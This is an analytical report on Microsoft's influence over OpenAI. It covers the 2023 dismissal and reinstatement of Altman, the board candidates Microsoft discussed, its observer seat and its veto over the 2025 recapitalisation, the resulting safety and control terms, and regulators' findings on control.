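The staff's loyalty to Altman is another possible reason they forced the board to back down. Pachocki and other researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had announced any jobs, and hundreds of employees posted messages of support for Altman online over the weekend. But well-known researchers could easily find work elsewhere, and posting a message was safe. Neither the resignations nor the messages are good evidence of what several hundred less famous employees would have done with their unvested stakes at risk.

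Those stakes also gave the staff a selfish reason to want Altman back. The $86 billion share sale was in danger without him, and Kahn reported that investors were threatening to pull out. But the same stakes made resigning expensive, because employees who left without compensation would have helped destroy the value they were trying to protect. Their finances therefore better explain why they protested than why the board should have believed they would leave.

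The board's handling of the dismissal is a stronger rival explanation. The directors had a 52-page memo from Sutskever about Altman's conduct, but told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati had, by some accounts, supplied much of the material behind Sutskever's concerns, but she did not tell her team. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had defended the decision on Friday afternoon, far fewer people might have signed the letter, leaving a smaller revolt for Microsoft's offer to support.

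Other employers would also have wanted OpenAI's staff. Murati and Nadella both worried about Google DeepMind and xAI hiring them, and Altman and Brockman had been thinking about founding a company. Many employees could have left without Microsoft's help, but they would probably have left more slowly and gone to different places. The board would then have had time to explain itself, promote new managers and make counter-offers. Only Microsoft could offer the whole team jobs within days, along with the right to use OpenAI's technology.

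The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people wanted to work for Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely than OpenAI to take safety seriously. She saw bringing Altman back as the best way to keep OpenAI together. Some of the 745 signatories might well have refused to move if the board had refused their demands, but the directors could have found out how many only by losing the others.

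Without Microsoft's offer, a staff revolt would probably still have led many of OpenAI's best researchers to leave, and might eventually have brought Altman back. It is much less likely that the board would have given in by Tuesday night. It had chosen Shear on Sunday despite the weekend's resignations and pressure from investors, and the biggest change over the next two days was that nearly all the staff could move to Microsoft together.

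### Nadella's account and McCauley's

At the trial, Nadella denied ever demanding Altman's reinstatement. McCauley remembered his position a little differently in a recorded deposition. As far as she could recall, when Nadella spoke with the directors after the dismissal, he "wanted to restore things to as they had been", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. The directors told him they did not think that was the right move.

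Both accounts can be true. Nadella could have told the directors what he wanted without demanding it, and his position as head of OpenAI's largest investor and only cloud supplier would have given his wishes weight. But McCauley's memory of a conversation with several directors is hard to reconcile with the regulator's finding that only one Microsoft executive and one director had direct contact. Courthouse News reported that Nadella also testified to discussions with "board members". The regulator relied on documents, so it may have missed a phone call that left no written record.

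Nadella described the job offer as a defensive move. In his deposition he called it a choice "in a world of bad choices" and "definitely not my preferred thing". He said the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave for Microsoft's competitors. He told the jury that Microsoft wanted to keep the team together, and that he did not want Altman and Brockman to start a separate company or recruiters to hire away the employees one by one.

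Nadella's fear of competitors is easy to believe. Murati had texted him about the same danger that Monday, long before the lawsuit. Nadella said at the trial that Microsoft was "outsourcing" much of its core development to OpenAI, according to GeekWire. If the researchers had moved to Google, Microsoft would have kept a licence to models that soon fell behind.

He was less convincing when he said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". A promise to hire anyone who resigned could only weaken the board's control over its staff, unless the board gave the staff what they wanted. He also thought the directors had handled the dismissal like amateurs, and told the court he never got a specific reason for it beyond their public statement, as GeekWire reported. He suspected jealousy or poor communication.

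The offer also protected Microsoft whichever way the board decided. If the directors had kept Shear, Microsoft would have had Altman, most of the researchers and a licence to the technology. But it would have had to pay $25 billion or more for the team, and the $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI would have lost much of its value. If the directors took Altman back, Microsoft would keep its partner and pay nothing, so Nadella had good reason to hope that nobody would accept the jobs.

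## Board seats, the observer and Microsoft's say over new directors

For several years Microsoft had the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board, but it never did. According to a footnote in the Competition and Markets Authority's decision, the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft this right. The 2023 agreements did not include it.

### The right Microsoft never used

The authority did not explain why Microsoft left the right unused or why it disappeared, so any explanation is inference. Microsoft may have seen less reason to add someone of its own because it already had a familiar face on the board. Musk's complaint alleges that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Microsoft's subsidiary LinkedIn, was a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI from March 2017 to March 2023. The allegation appears in *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025),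 a brief that the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC filed in Musk's case. Hoffman was not Microsoft's appointee, however, and at OpenAI he owed his loyalty to the charity.

Microsoft may also have wanted to avoid looking like OpenAI's owner. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the text of the January ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, quotes notes from the October 2020 meeting at which Microsoft executives discussed "effectively owning" OpenAI. They did not want "to get caught up in something". A Microsoft appointee would have strengthened the impression of ownership and given Microsoft only one vote on a board that had eight members in 2019.

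Neither explanation accounts for the timing. Microsoft gave up its right to appoint a director in January 2023, two months before Hoffman left and just as it was committing another $10 billion. Competition between the companies is a plausible reason. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, Microsoft was about to launch its own chatbot, and US law forbids one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations. OpenAI may also simply have asked for the change. By April 2023, Microsoft no longer shared a director with OpenAI or had the right to appoint one.

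A Microsoft director could not have blocked Altman's dismissal that November. With seven directors instead of six, four would still have been a majority, and four signed the document. Microsoft might not have heard about the plan in advance either, since Altman was a director and found out only after the four had decided.

### The names discussed on 21 November 2023

Microsoft had much more say over directors on 21 November 2023, although it had no right to appoint any. That day Altman, who was still negotiating his return, texted about candidates with Nadella and Scott, who later brought in Smith. The messages became exhibits in Musk's lawsuit, at first with most of the names blacked out. GeekWire reported many of those names in May 2026.

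The plan that morning was a five-member board. Nadella asked whether it was still Summers, one other person "and you three", presumably including Altman. Altman replied that Summers was confirmed but the other places were "still up in air". He then asked whether a particular candidate would "be ok with you", and Nadella answered "No", according to GeekWire. Scott's "Strong strong no" was about Diane Greene, the former chief executive of Google Cloud, who was probably the candidate Altman had just asked about.

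| Candidate | Who suggested them | Microsoft's reaction | Joined the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Probably Altman | Nadella and Scott objected | No |
| Bing Gordon, games executive and former Amazon director | Scott | Nadella objected | No |
| Belinda Johnson, former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Not reported | Scott called her "great" | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | Nadella's own choice | March 2024 |
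| Ursula Burns, former head of Xerox | Nadella | Nadella's own choice | No |
| Anne Sweeney, former Disney television executive | Smith | "Solid, thoughtful, calm" (Smith) | No |
| Leslie Kilgore, former Netflix marketing chief | Smith | "Very reasonable" (Scott) | No |
| Larry Summers, former US treasury secretary | Already in Altman's plan | Smith thought him too risky | November 2023 |

Scott suggested six more people, including Jeff Weiner, a former chief executive of LinkedIn, and Amy Rao, co-chair of Human Rights Watch. He also joked that he could quit Microsoft for six months and take a seat himself, and Nadella responded with a thumbs down. Not counting Scott, GeekWire names eleven people whom Microsoft's executives suggested. None of them joined the board that night, and only Desmond-Hellmann has joined since.

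Altman eventually proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, under which he would return as chief executive but not as a director. Smith warned him, "Your future would be decided by Larry." He thought Summers was smart "but so mercurial", and called the choice "too risky a proposition". Altman said he would accept it, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked, "can you guys live with it?"

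Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night instead of answering yes or no, and Altman sent him the number. Altman later thanked the executives at Microsoft, the charity's main supplier, for their trust. He said he was excited to reach a "long-term configuration you can really depend on" for the charity's board.

### A veto or a consultation

GeekWire described the exchange as "something closer to a shadow veto", in which Microsoft screened the people who would oversee the charity's mission. But the Competition and Markets Authority found that the board consulted Microsoft only indirectly, through Altman, after agreeing in principle that he could return, and that Microsoft's role "was not decisive". The authority redacted the next sentence, so the public cannot see what else it relied on.

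The texts best support a Microsoft veto where the company's commercial interests were at stake. Nadella opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Google and Amazon, and neither joined the board, but the texts do not show that his objections kept them off it. The outgoing directors may not have wanted Greene either, and Scott dropped Gordon before anyone outside the conversation had considered him.

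Summers joined despite Smith's doubts, but this is only limited evidence against a Microsoft veto. Smith was worried about Altman's future rather than Microsoft's business, and Nadella never told Altman to refuse. If Nadella had given the same flat "No" he gave earlier in the day, Altman might have asked the directors for someone else.

The board that emerged is better evidence for the authority's view. Altman did not get the seat that the five-member plan seems to have offered him. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, stayed. Taylor and Summers later oversaw an independent review of the dismissal, so Smith's warning had some basis. Altman and Microsoft probably would not have chosen these terms if they could have dictated the outcome. The outgoing directors still had the votes, and they presumably insisted on concessions in return for leaving.

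Microsoft's objections still carried weight, because Altman needed its job offer as a fallback and had good reason not to propose anyone it strongly opposed. Microsoft could probably rule out some candidates, but it could not choose the board. Both descriptions are defensible because GeekWire was describing the power to exclude people, while the authority was looking for the power to determine the result. For one afternoon, Microsoft's informal say covered every vacant seat, whereas its right under the old contracts had covered only one.

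OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict. The jury therefore did not have to decide what the texts proved.

### Nadella's answers at trial

Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, according to GeekWire. He said he had objected to Greene and Gordon because they had links to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

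Microsoft's concern was reasonable, since OpenAI's directors could see confidential information about its plans, and a director with ties to Google or Amazon might have been in an awkward position. But the charity's interests were different. Greene had run one of Azure's main competitors, so she could have told the other directors whether Microsoft's exclusive terms were fair and how hard it would be to leave.

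Molo asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem. He said OpenAI needed a board with "the right sort of maturity" to make sure the company "doesn't blow up". As an investor and supplier, Microsoft most needed stability from OpenAI. The charity needed stability too, but its directors also had to be willing to disrupt the business if the mission required it.

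Among the people Nadella suggested, Weiner had run LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Kilgore had been on LinkedIn's board. Most of the others were experienced executives with no obvious tie to Microsoft. None of this shows that Nadella wanted directors who would take orders from Microsoft. The company had little need for such directors if it could get cautious ones, who would be unlikely to dismiss a successful chief executive without consulting OpenAI's largest investor.

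### What an observer could do

On 29 November 2023 OpenAI announced that its new board would include a non-voting observer for Microsoft. In the same message Altman thanked Microsoft's Nadella, Scott, Hood and Smith for having "had our backs". Microsoft had pushed for the observer position, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). This was consistent with Nadella's earlier public statement that Microsoft did not want a board seat, because an observer is not a director.

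Microsoft gained the right to appoint an observer to OpenAI's board in December and chose Dee Templeton, its vice-president for technology and research partnerships and operations. She had worked at Microsoft for more than 25 years. By early January she was attending meetings, according to Bloomberg News' *Microsoft Picks Dee Templeton as OpenAI Board Observer* (2024).

Fast Company Middle East reported that Templeton could attend board meetings and see confidential information but could not vote on anything, including the choice of directors. Observers can usually also speak at meetings. OpenAI had only three voting directors at first, so an executive from its largest investor would have been hard to ignore. By July 2024, the board had eight voting directors.

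A director appointed by Microsoft would have had to put the charity's purposes ahead of Microsoft's. Observers generally owe no such duty, although they usually have to keep what they hear confidential. This made the observer seat more useful to Microsoft in some ways than the director's seat it had never filled, because Templeton could listen to the board's discussions as a Microsoft executive without taking responsibility for its decisions.

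Boards normally keep the right to exclude an observer from some discussions. A company can lose the legal privilege that keeps its lawyers' advice confidential if an outsider is present. A board will also want to discuss a contract without the other party listening. The terms of Microsoft's seat are not public, but OpenAI's board would have had good reason to exclude Microsoft's observer from discussions of two subjects in early 2024. The law firm WilmerHale was reviewing Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI had to negotiate with Microsoft for more computing power. Even an excluded observer, however, learns that the board is discussing something sensitive.

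The seat's main value to Microsoft was early warning. If the directors were losing confidence in Altman or considering whether to withhold a model, Templeton might have noticed before they voted. Microsoft could then have raised its concerns while the directors were still undecided, which would have been much easier than offering to hire most of the company afterwards. But she would not have seen a decision that directors reached in private, as the four who dismissed Altman did.

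### Why Microsoft gave up the seat

Microsoft gave up its observer seat with immediate effect in a letter dated 9 July 2024. It said the role had provided "insights into the board's activities without compromising its independence". Microsoft said that after eight months of "significant progress" by the new board, it no longer thought its "limited role as an observer" was necessary.

The stated reason is believable, since Microsoft had asked for the seat during a crisis that was now over. But regulators had given it another reason to leave. *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* (Bass, 2024) reports that competition authorities in Europe and the United States were concerned about Microsoft's influence, and that the UK authority was considering a deeper investigation. On 8 July, the day before the letter, Microsoft had argued in a submission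 to the UK authority that OpenAI acted independently. Having an observer on OpenAI's board did not help that argument. The authority later cited the end of the seat as a sign that Microsoft's influence had limits.

OpenAI may have wanted the change too. It had planned to give Phil Schiller, an Apple executive, a similar seat after agreeing to put ChatGPT into Apple's devices. Executives from both Microsoft and Apple would then have heard OpenAI discuss its plans. OpenAI dropped the idea and decided to have no observers at all. Axios noted that Microsoft's letter "confirmed" a decision, which suggests that the companies had already discussed it.

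The observer seat also carried a legal risk in the United States, where section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, restricts competitors from sharing directors. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice and FTC argued that a board observer may count as a director "in certain circumstances", because a company should not be able to get into a competitor's meetings by changing its representative's title. They added that resignation does not necessarily end the problem, since the company may still hold sensitive information from the meetings. The FTC's commissioners were unanimous, according to Cadwalader's *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws’ Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates*.

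The agencies took no position on whether Templeton's role had broken the law, and Microsoft might have had a defence. The ban does not apply if either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales. Microsoft's revenue in financial year 2024 was about $245 billion, so its sales in competition with OpenAI would have had to reach about $4.9 billion for the ban to apply. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the judge refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which covered the alleged board ties, because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win.

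### The seat and Microsoft's contact with management

OpenAI replaced the observer with regular meetings for partners and investors, including Microsoft, Apple, Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. Bass quotes OpenAI's plan to "share progress on our mission" and improve collaboration on safety and security. These meetings gave Microsoft less access than the observer seat had. OpenAI's managers could choose what to present, whereas board papers have to include what directors need to make a decision. Microsoft would also hear it alongside other companies.

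But Microsoft had never relied on the board for most of its information. The partnership provided for regular contact between senior decision-makers at both companies, and the Competition and Markets Authority found from internal documents that Microsoft regularly engaged with OpenAI's senior managers. Nadella could ask Altman directly about plans for ChatGPT. Nobody had told two of the charity's directors about its launch beforehand. On commercial matters, Microsoft was probably better informed than some of the directors who legally controlled OpenAI.

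In November 2023, Microsoft had no view of the directors that did not depend on Altman or his executives. The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board* states that Microsoft previously had no insight into the board, though that was true only after Hoffman left. The observer seat partly filled this gap. It mattered most in the first few months, when Altman was not a director and two members of the new board were overseeing the review of his dismissal.

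Altman, the person at OpenAI whom Microsoft's executives knew best, rejoined the board in March 2024, which let him attend its meetings, read its papers and vote. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat four months later, it lost an independent source of information about the directors but kept its access to Altman.

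## Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's change of corporate form

When Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, it kept the more useful right to block a change in the legal form of OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI was about to ask for its consent to such a change. By that October, news had emerged that OpenAI wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shares but also a stated public purpose.

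### How OpenAI counted its investors' votes

Microsoft's veto dates from its first investment in OpenAI. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, describes Microsoft's power to approve "Major Decisions", including changes to the subsidiary's structure, payouts to its investors, and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire's list does not include model releases.

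Microsoft's veto came from the contract among the subsidiary's investors, which was separate from the partnership agreement on compute and licences. A Major Decision needed the support of limited partners who had contributed more than half of the limited partners' money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so its vote alone decided whether the investors approved or blocked a change. The charity still managed the subsidiary, however, and could decline to propose a change.

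Microsoft's veto depended on OpenAI counting votes by money contributed, not by ownership. In July 2019 Brockman told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the subsidiary, so it would have needed allies to block anything if votes had followed ownership. Its share of the limited partners' contributions could still be larger if, as seems likely, the charity's and employees' interests counted towards ownership but not towards those contributions.

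OpenAI could have ended the veto by raising more from other investors than from Microsoft, but for years it raised more from Microsoft. If the other investors added nothing to their $180 million or so from 2019, Microsoft's share of the money would have been about 94% after its 2021 investment and nearly 99% once it had paid everything it promised in 2023. Other investors would then have needed to put in about $13 billion to outvote it. According to GeekWire, Wetter, the Microsoft deals executive, acknowledged at the trial in May 2026 that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital and had held effective approval rights over major transactions.

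### Whether the veto survived the 2023 agreement

The companies replaced the investors' 2019 contract in 2021 and again in 2023, so GeekWire cannot be quite right in attributing Microsoft's power over the 2025 conversion to the 2019 agreement. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, the 2023 version let investors vote only on matters related to "typical financial investor protections". The authority blacked out the footnote attached to that phrase, so the public text does not show which decisions needed a vote.

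The phrase is compatible with a veto, though it sounds weaker. Investors commonly get a vote on a merger, a dissolution or a change of legal form, because each can alter what they own. This right, routine when many investors share it, becomes powerful when one investor has nearly all the votes and the company badly needs the change.

Wetter confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft's approval rights covered turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. He also testified that Microsoft had "Zero voting rights" and said, "We have no role, to be super clear." GeekWire quotes these words just after noting that Microsoft had no board seat, so he was probably talking about the nonprofit board. If so, his testimony is consistent, since Microsoft had no vote on who ran the charity or the business but could, as an investor in the subsidiary, refuse a short list of changes. Still, "no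 role" understates Microsoft's position, because OpenAI needed its consent for those changes.

### The deadline at the end of 2025

On 27 December 2024 the charity's board announced its plan for the conversion, which OpenAI called "Project Watershed" internally. The board wanted OpenAI to be able to raise money on more conventional terms, without caps on investors' returns. The SoftBank-led financing would go ahead only if OpenAI completed the conversion by the end of 2025, which it could not do without Microsoft's consent.

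OpenAI therefore had about a year to get Microsoft's signature, while Microsoft could keep its existing rights for as long as the talks lasted. A simple bargaining model shows why this helped Microsoft. Suppose the two sides split the gains from agreeing equally, and missing the deadline would cost OpenAI's other owners $10 billion and Microsoft nothing. An agreement then saves $10 billion, and Microsoft can expect $5 billion of it for signing. Microsoft does not have to threaten anyone, because both sides can see what delay would cost.

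In reality, Microsoft also stood to lose from a missed deadline, because it had a claim to roughly a third of OpenAI's early profits. If a missed deadline destroyed $10 billion of OpenAI's value, Microsoft might bear $3.3 billion of the loss and everyone else $6.7 billion. With the same equal split, the deadline would improve Microsoft's terms by only about $1.7 billion. The conversion would also remove the caps on Microsoft's returns, which gave it its own reason to settle. The deadline probably strengthened Microsoft's position, but by less than a simple account of the veto would suggest.

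On 17 October 2024, ten weeks before its board announced the plan, OpenAI told the Competition and Markets Authority that Microsoft had an incentive to use something as leverage over the restructuring "to enhance its influence on OpenAI". The authority redacted the source of leverage, but it was almost certainly the veto, because the next sentence describes it as a type of financial investor protection and then as a "right".

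OpenAI's complaint was about Microsoft's incentives. In the published text, OpenAI does not accuse Microsoft of having already acted on them. The authority went a little further, writing that the way Microsoft "may have used this right" was consistent with a high degree of influence, which is not a finding that Microsoft did use it.

### What OpenAI was worth and who got how much

The two companies' bankers valued OpenAI very differently. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion.

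The lower figure, which came from Microsoft's adviser, favored Microsoft. Microsoft was exchanging capped claims for a percentage of the company, and a claim with a fixed maximum takes up more of a small company than of a large one. On the 2023 terms, Microsoft's caps came to $92 billion of the $275 billion that OpenAI had to distribute before the charity received the rest. The table shows how those terms would have divided OpenAI if it had paid out its whole value at once, in proportion to everyone's targets.

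| Value of OpenAI | Microsoft's share | Charity's share |
|---|---|---|
| $122 billion to $177 billion (Morgan Stanley) | 33% | 2% |
| $353 billion (Goldman Sachs) | 26% | 24% |
| $500 billion (implied when the deal closed) | 18% | 46% |
| Actual shares in October 2025 | 32.5% before recent funding rounds, about 27% after | About 26% after |

Microsoft's 32.5% is close to what its own adviser's valuation would have given it. The charity did far better than Morgan Stanley's range implied and roughly as well as Goldman's figure did, so employees and other investors seem to have borne much of the cost. The comparison is crude because it leaves out the annual rises in Microsoft's cap, treats a valuation as cash, and ignores the cloud and licence rights Microsoft was also trading. At $500 billion the old terms would have favoured the charity most, but investors paid that price for shares without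 caps. Altman said in his deposition that this was the "willing buyer-willing seller market price, so I won't argue with it".

The companies agreed on the main terms on 11 September 2025 in a memorandum that set Microsoft's stake at 32.5%. It was nonbinding, according to the order published by FindLaw, and gave them 45 days to complete the deal. They closed on 28 October, two days later than planned but nine weeks before SoftBank's deadline. OpenAI put Microsoft's final stake at roughly 27% of the company, counting the shares held by employees, investors and the charity. The stake was smaller because new investors' shares made up about 17% of the company.

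| | What Microsoft gave | What Microsoft received |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Consent to the conversion, and its capped claims on profits | Shares worth about $135 billion, with no cap |
| Cloud | Its right of first refusal on new compute | OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services |
| Technology | Its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware | Rights to models and products until 2032, including any AGI |

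Wetter told the jury that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it sounds, because OpenAI had little reason to submit a plan it knew Microsoft would refuse. Microsoft gave its consent in October 2025 after negotiating what it would get in return. If Wetter was right, though, Microsoft never formally blocked a change the charity wanted to make.

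### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. The charity's own board had announced the restructuring, and the first version of the plan would have removed the charity from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024, and she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control. Jennings hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms.

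The two officials, Jennings and Bonta, represented the public that the charity exists to benefit, whereas Microsoft's veto was only meant to protect its investment. OpenAI's need to close the deal by the end of the year presumably strengthened the officials' position as well as Microsoft's.

The most detailed public record of the result is a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025. It shows that the charity now controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than by owning the company's manager, as it did before. These shares give the charity's board the sole power to appoint the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, however many ordinary shares others buy. GeekWire was right to call the charity a minority shareholder, but wrong to describe OpenAI as a company the charity "had once controlled".

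While the charity holds its Class N shares, the company needs its written approval to:

- change the company's mission or its governance guidelines;
- merge, sell itself or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the charity's rights.

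The list overlaps with the Major Decisions of 2019, which also covered mergers and changes of structure. Microsoft had approval rights over those decisions under the old contract, and the charity now has a version of those rights. Neither attorney general's document gives Microsoft a similar list, though Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI might still contain some protections.

Both states describe the power to appoint directors as the charity's "sole" power, but they omit that word when describing its power to remove them, so other shareholders might also be able to remove directors. The exceptions for one class of ordinary shares, Class B, also suggest this, because they would hardly be needed if those shares carried no vote on directors. Even if investors could remove a director, the charity would choose the replacement.

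Under the memorandum, the charity's board can also decide on its own to give up the charity's Class N shares. The charity must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a loss of its appointment rights. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, so he would have to go to court to stop either one.

### The safety conditions

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of Microsoft or other shareholders. This protects the charity on the subject where it has the most reason to disagree with investors, but it is narrower than the old rule. Before the recapitalisation, investors had agreed that the subsidiary's duty to OpenAI's Charter came ahead of their returns in general. The new rule doesn't cover a decision about prices or a cloud contract unless someone can show that it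 is a safety matter.

The charity's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but Zico Kolter, who was chair when the deal closed, may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives whatever information its directors regularly receive. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, so this access could be as useful as the power to stop a release.

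California also required a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Under a separate contract, the company must supply the charity, free of charge, with the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides. The second contract gives the charity a right to use some of what it transferred to the subsidiary in 2019.

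The charity had until 28 October 2026, one year after the deal, to have at least two directors who were not also directors of the company, and Kolter could be one of them. Everyone else could still serve on both boards. A director on both boards may have to judge, for the charity, decisions he or she made for the company. OpenAI promised annual training on the two sets of duties, which the company's chief compliance officer would help provide.

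Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the April 2025 open letter, had criticized the original plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. The campaigners thought the most important gain was the rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission.

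Before the deal, the consumer group Public Citizen urged the two officials in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* to reject a plan that would give the charity a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had plainly been operating as a for-profit business since at least November 2023. After the deal, Public Citizen's co-president Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory" and that there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, but it does not help OpenAI's case much because the board reversed it within five days.

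### Ownership and the planned share listing in late 2026

Microsoft's and the charity's stakes have probably both shrunk since October 2025, because OpenAI has kept selling new shares. At the time of the trial in May 2026, the charity's stake was worth nearly $200 billion, or about 23% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, down from about 26%. If the new shares diluted Microsoft's stake by the same proportion, it would have fallen from 27% to about 24%.

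OpenAI raised a further $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A sale of that size would reduce each existing stake by less than 1% of its size. On these assumptions, the charity's shares were worth about $290 billion in late 2026 and Microsoft's about $300 billion. These estimates would be wrong if either had bought or sold shares in the meantime.

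OpenAI also took its first formal step towards selling shares to the public in June 2026, when it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, telling Fortune's editor-in-chief "I would say not 2026" and mentioning the work OpenAI still had to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that market conditions were not the reason for the delay.

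A listing would dilute the charity's financial stake again, but it would not by itself affect the Class N shares. Judging by California's list, the company would need the charity's separate approval only if the shares it sold could vote on directors. Without that vote, public shareholders would own part of a company whose directors they could not appoint, as Microsoft does now.

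## Whether regulators and courts found influence or control

Between December 2023 and May 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, the European Commission, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a federal court in California examined Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. None found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Only the UK authority published a reasoned judgment of how much influence Microsoft had, and it thought the influence was considerable.

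### The UK's three levels of control

UK merger law lets the Competition and Markets Authority review a deal that gives one business any of three levels of control over another, including some short of an outright takeover.

| Level | What the acquirer can do |
|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals |
| De facto control | Determine the company's policy, without a controlling legal interest |
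| Legal control | Run the company through a controlling interest |

"Policy" here means how a company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals.

The authority can also review a rise from one level to the next, but not a rise within a level. Suppose influence could be scored from 0 to 100, with material influence starting at 20 and de facto control at 70. An investor whose score rose from 25 to 65 would gain a great deal of power, but the authority could not review the change. A rise from 65 to 72 would count as a new merger, which it could review.

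The authority accepts that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. One reason is that an investor can determine a company's decision by vetoing the alternatives. Suppose a company can launch a product alone, with a rival cloud provider or with its main investor. If the investor can block the first two options, it has in effect chosen the third. The authority therefore looks at the whole relationship, including votes, board seats, loans and supply contracts. In AI cases it also considers whether a developer depends on a partner for compute, distribution or future collaboration.

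### Why Microsoft's influence since 2019 escaped review

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) believes that Microsoft acquired material influence over OpenAI with its first investment in July 2019. The CMA did not investigate then because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. The law gives the CMA four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, starting when the deal closes or its main facts become known, whichever is later. That period had long passed by the time OpenAI was commercially important.

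On 1 February 2023, Microsoft sent the authority a briefing note about the new partnership agreement. The authority again decided not to investigate, reasoning that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and that the new agreements had not changed this. Microsoft was committing another $10 billion and gaining wider rights to OpenAI's technology, but extra influence within the same level did not count as a change.

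Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 gave the authority a reason to suspect that Microsoft had gained a higher level of control over OpenAI. On 8 December 2023 it invited comments on the partnership. According to its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry began only on 4 March 2025, and the authority announced its decision the next day. It therefore did nearly all the work in a preliminary stage that lasted almost 15 months, while Microsoft and OpenAI were changing the contracts it was examining.

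### The March 2025 decision

The authority concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy and used that influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own objectives. But the authority did not believe Microsoft could determine that policy. Without a change of control there was no merger to review, so it closed the case.

The authority's evidence of influence came from Microsoft's investment, its supply of compute and its rights over OpenAI's technology. But the authority also cited occasions when OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests, including when it looked for new investors. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion and obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from a group of banks. Microsoft had supplied nearly all of OpenAI's earlier capital, but it contributed only $750 million of the $6.6 billion, or about 11%.

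In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, the companies announced an agreement that loosened Azure's exclusivity. The authority gave this agreement particular weight. It thought the new terms reduced OpenAI's overall reliance on Microsoft, though it noted that they had "important limitations".

The decision is limited evidence about whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI in earlier years. The authority found that Microsoft did not "currently" control OpenAI and inferred that there had been no change of control. It made no separate finding about 2023 or 2024, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to buy computing power elsewhere. The case for control was probably stronger then. However, the authority did not suggest that it would have decided differently, and some of its examples of OpenAI's independence come from those years.

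The authority also warned that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". It had stopped at the first legal test and never assessed the partnership's effect on competition. If it had gone further, it would have examined whether Microsoft could keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud companies and software makers. It was also concerned about the market for AI computing power, in which OpenAI could be an important customer for Microsoft's competitors.

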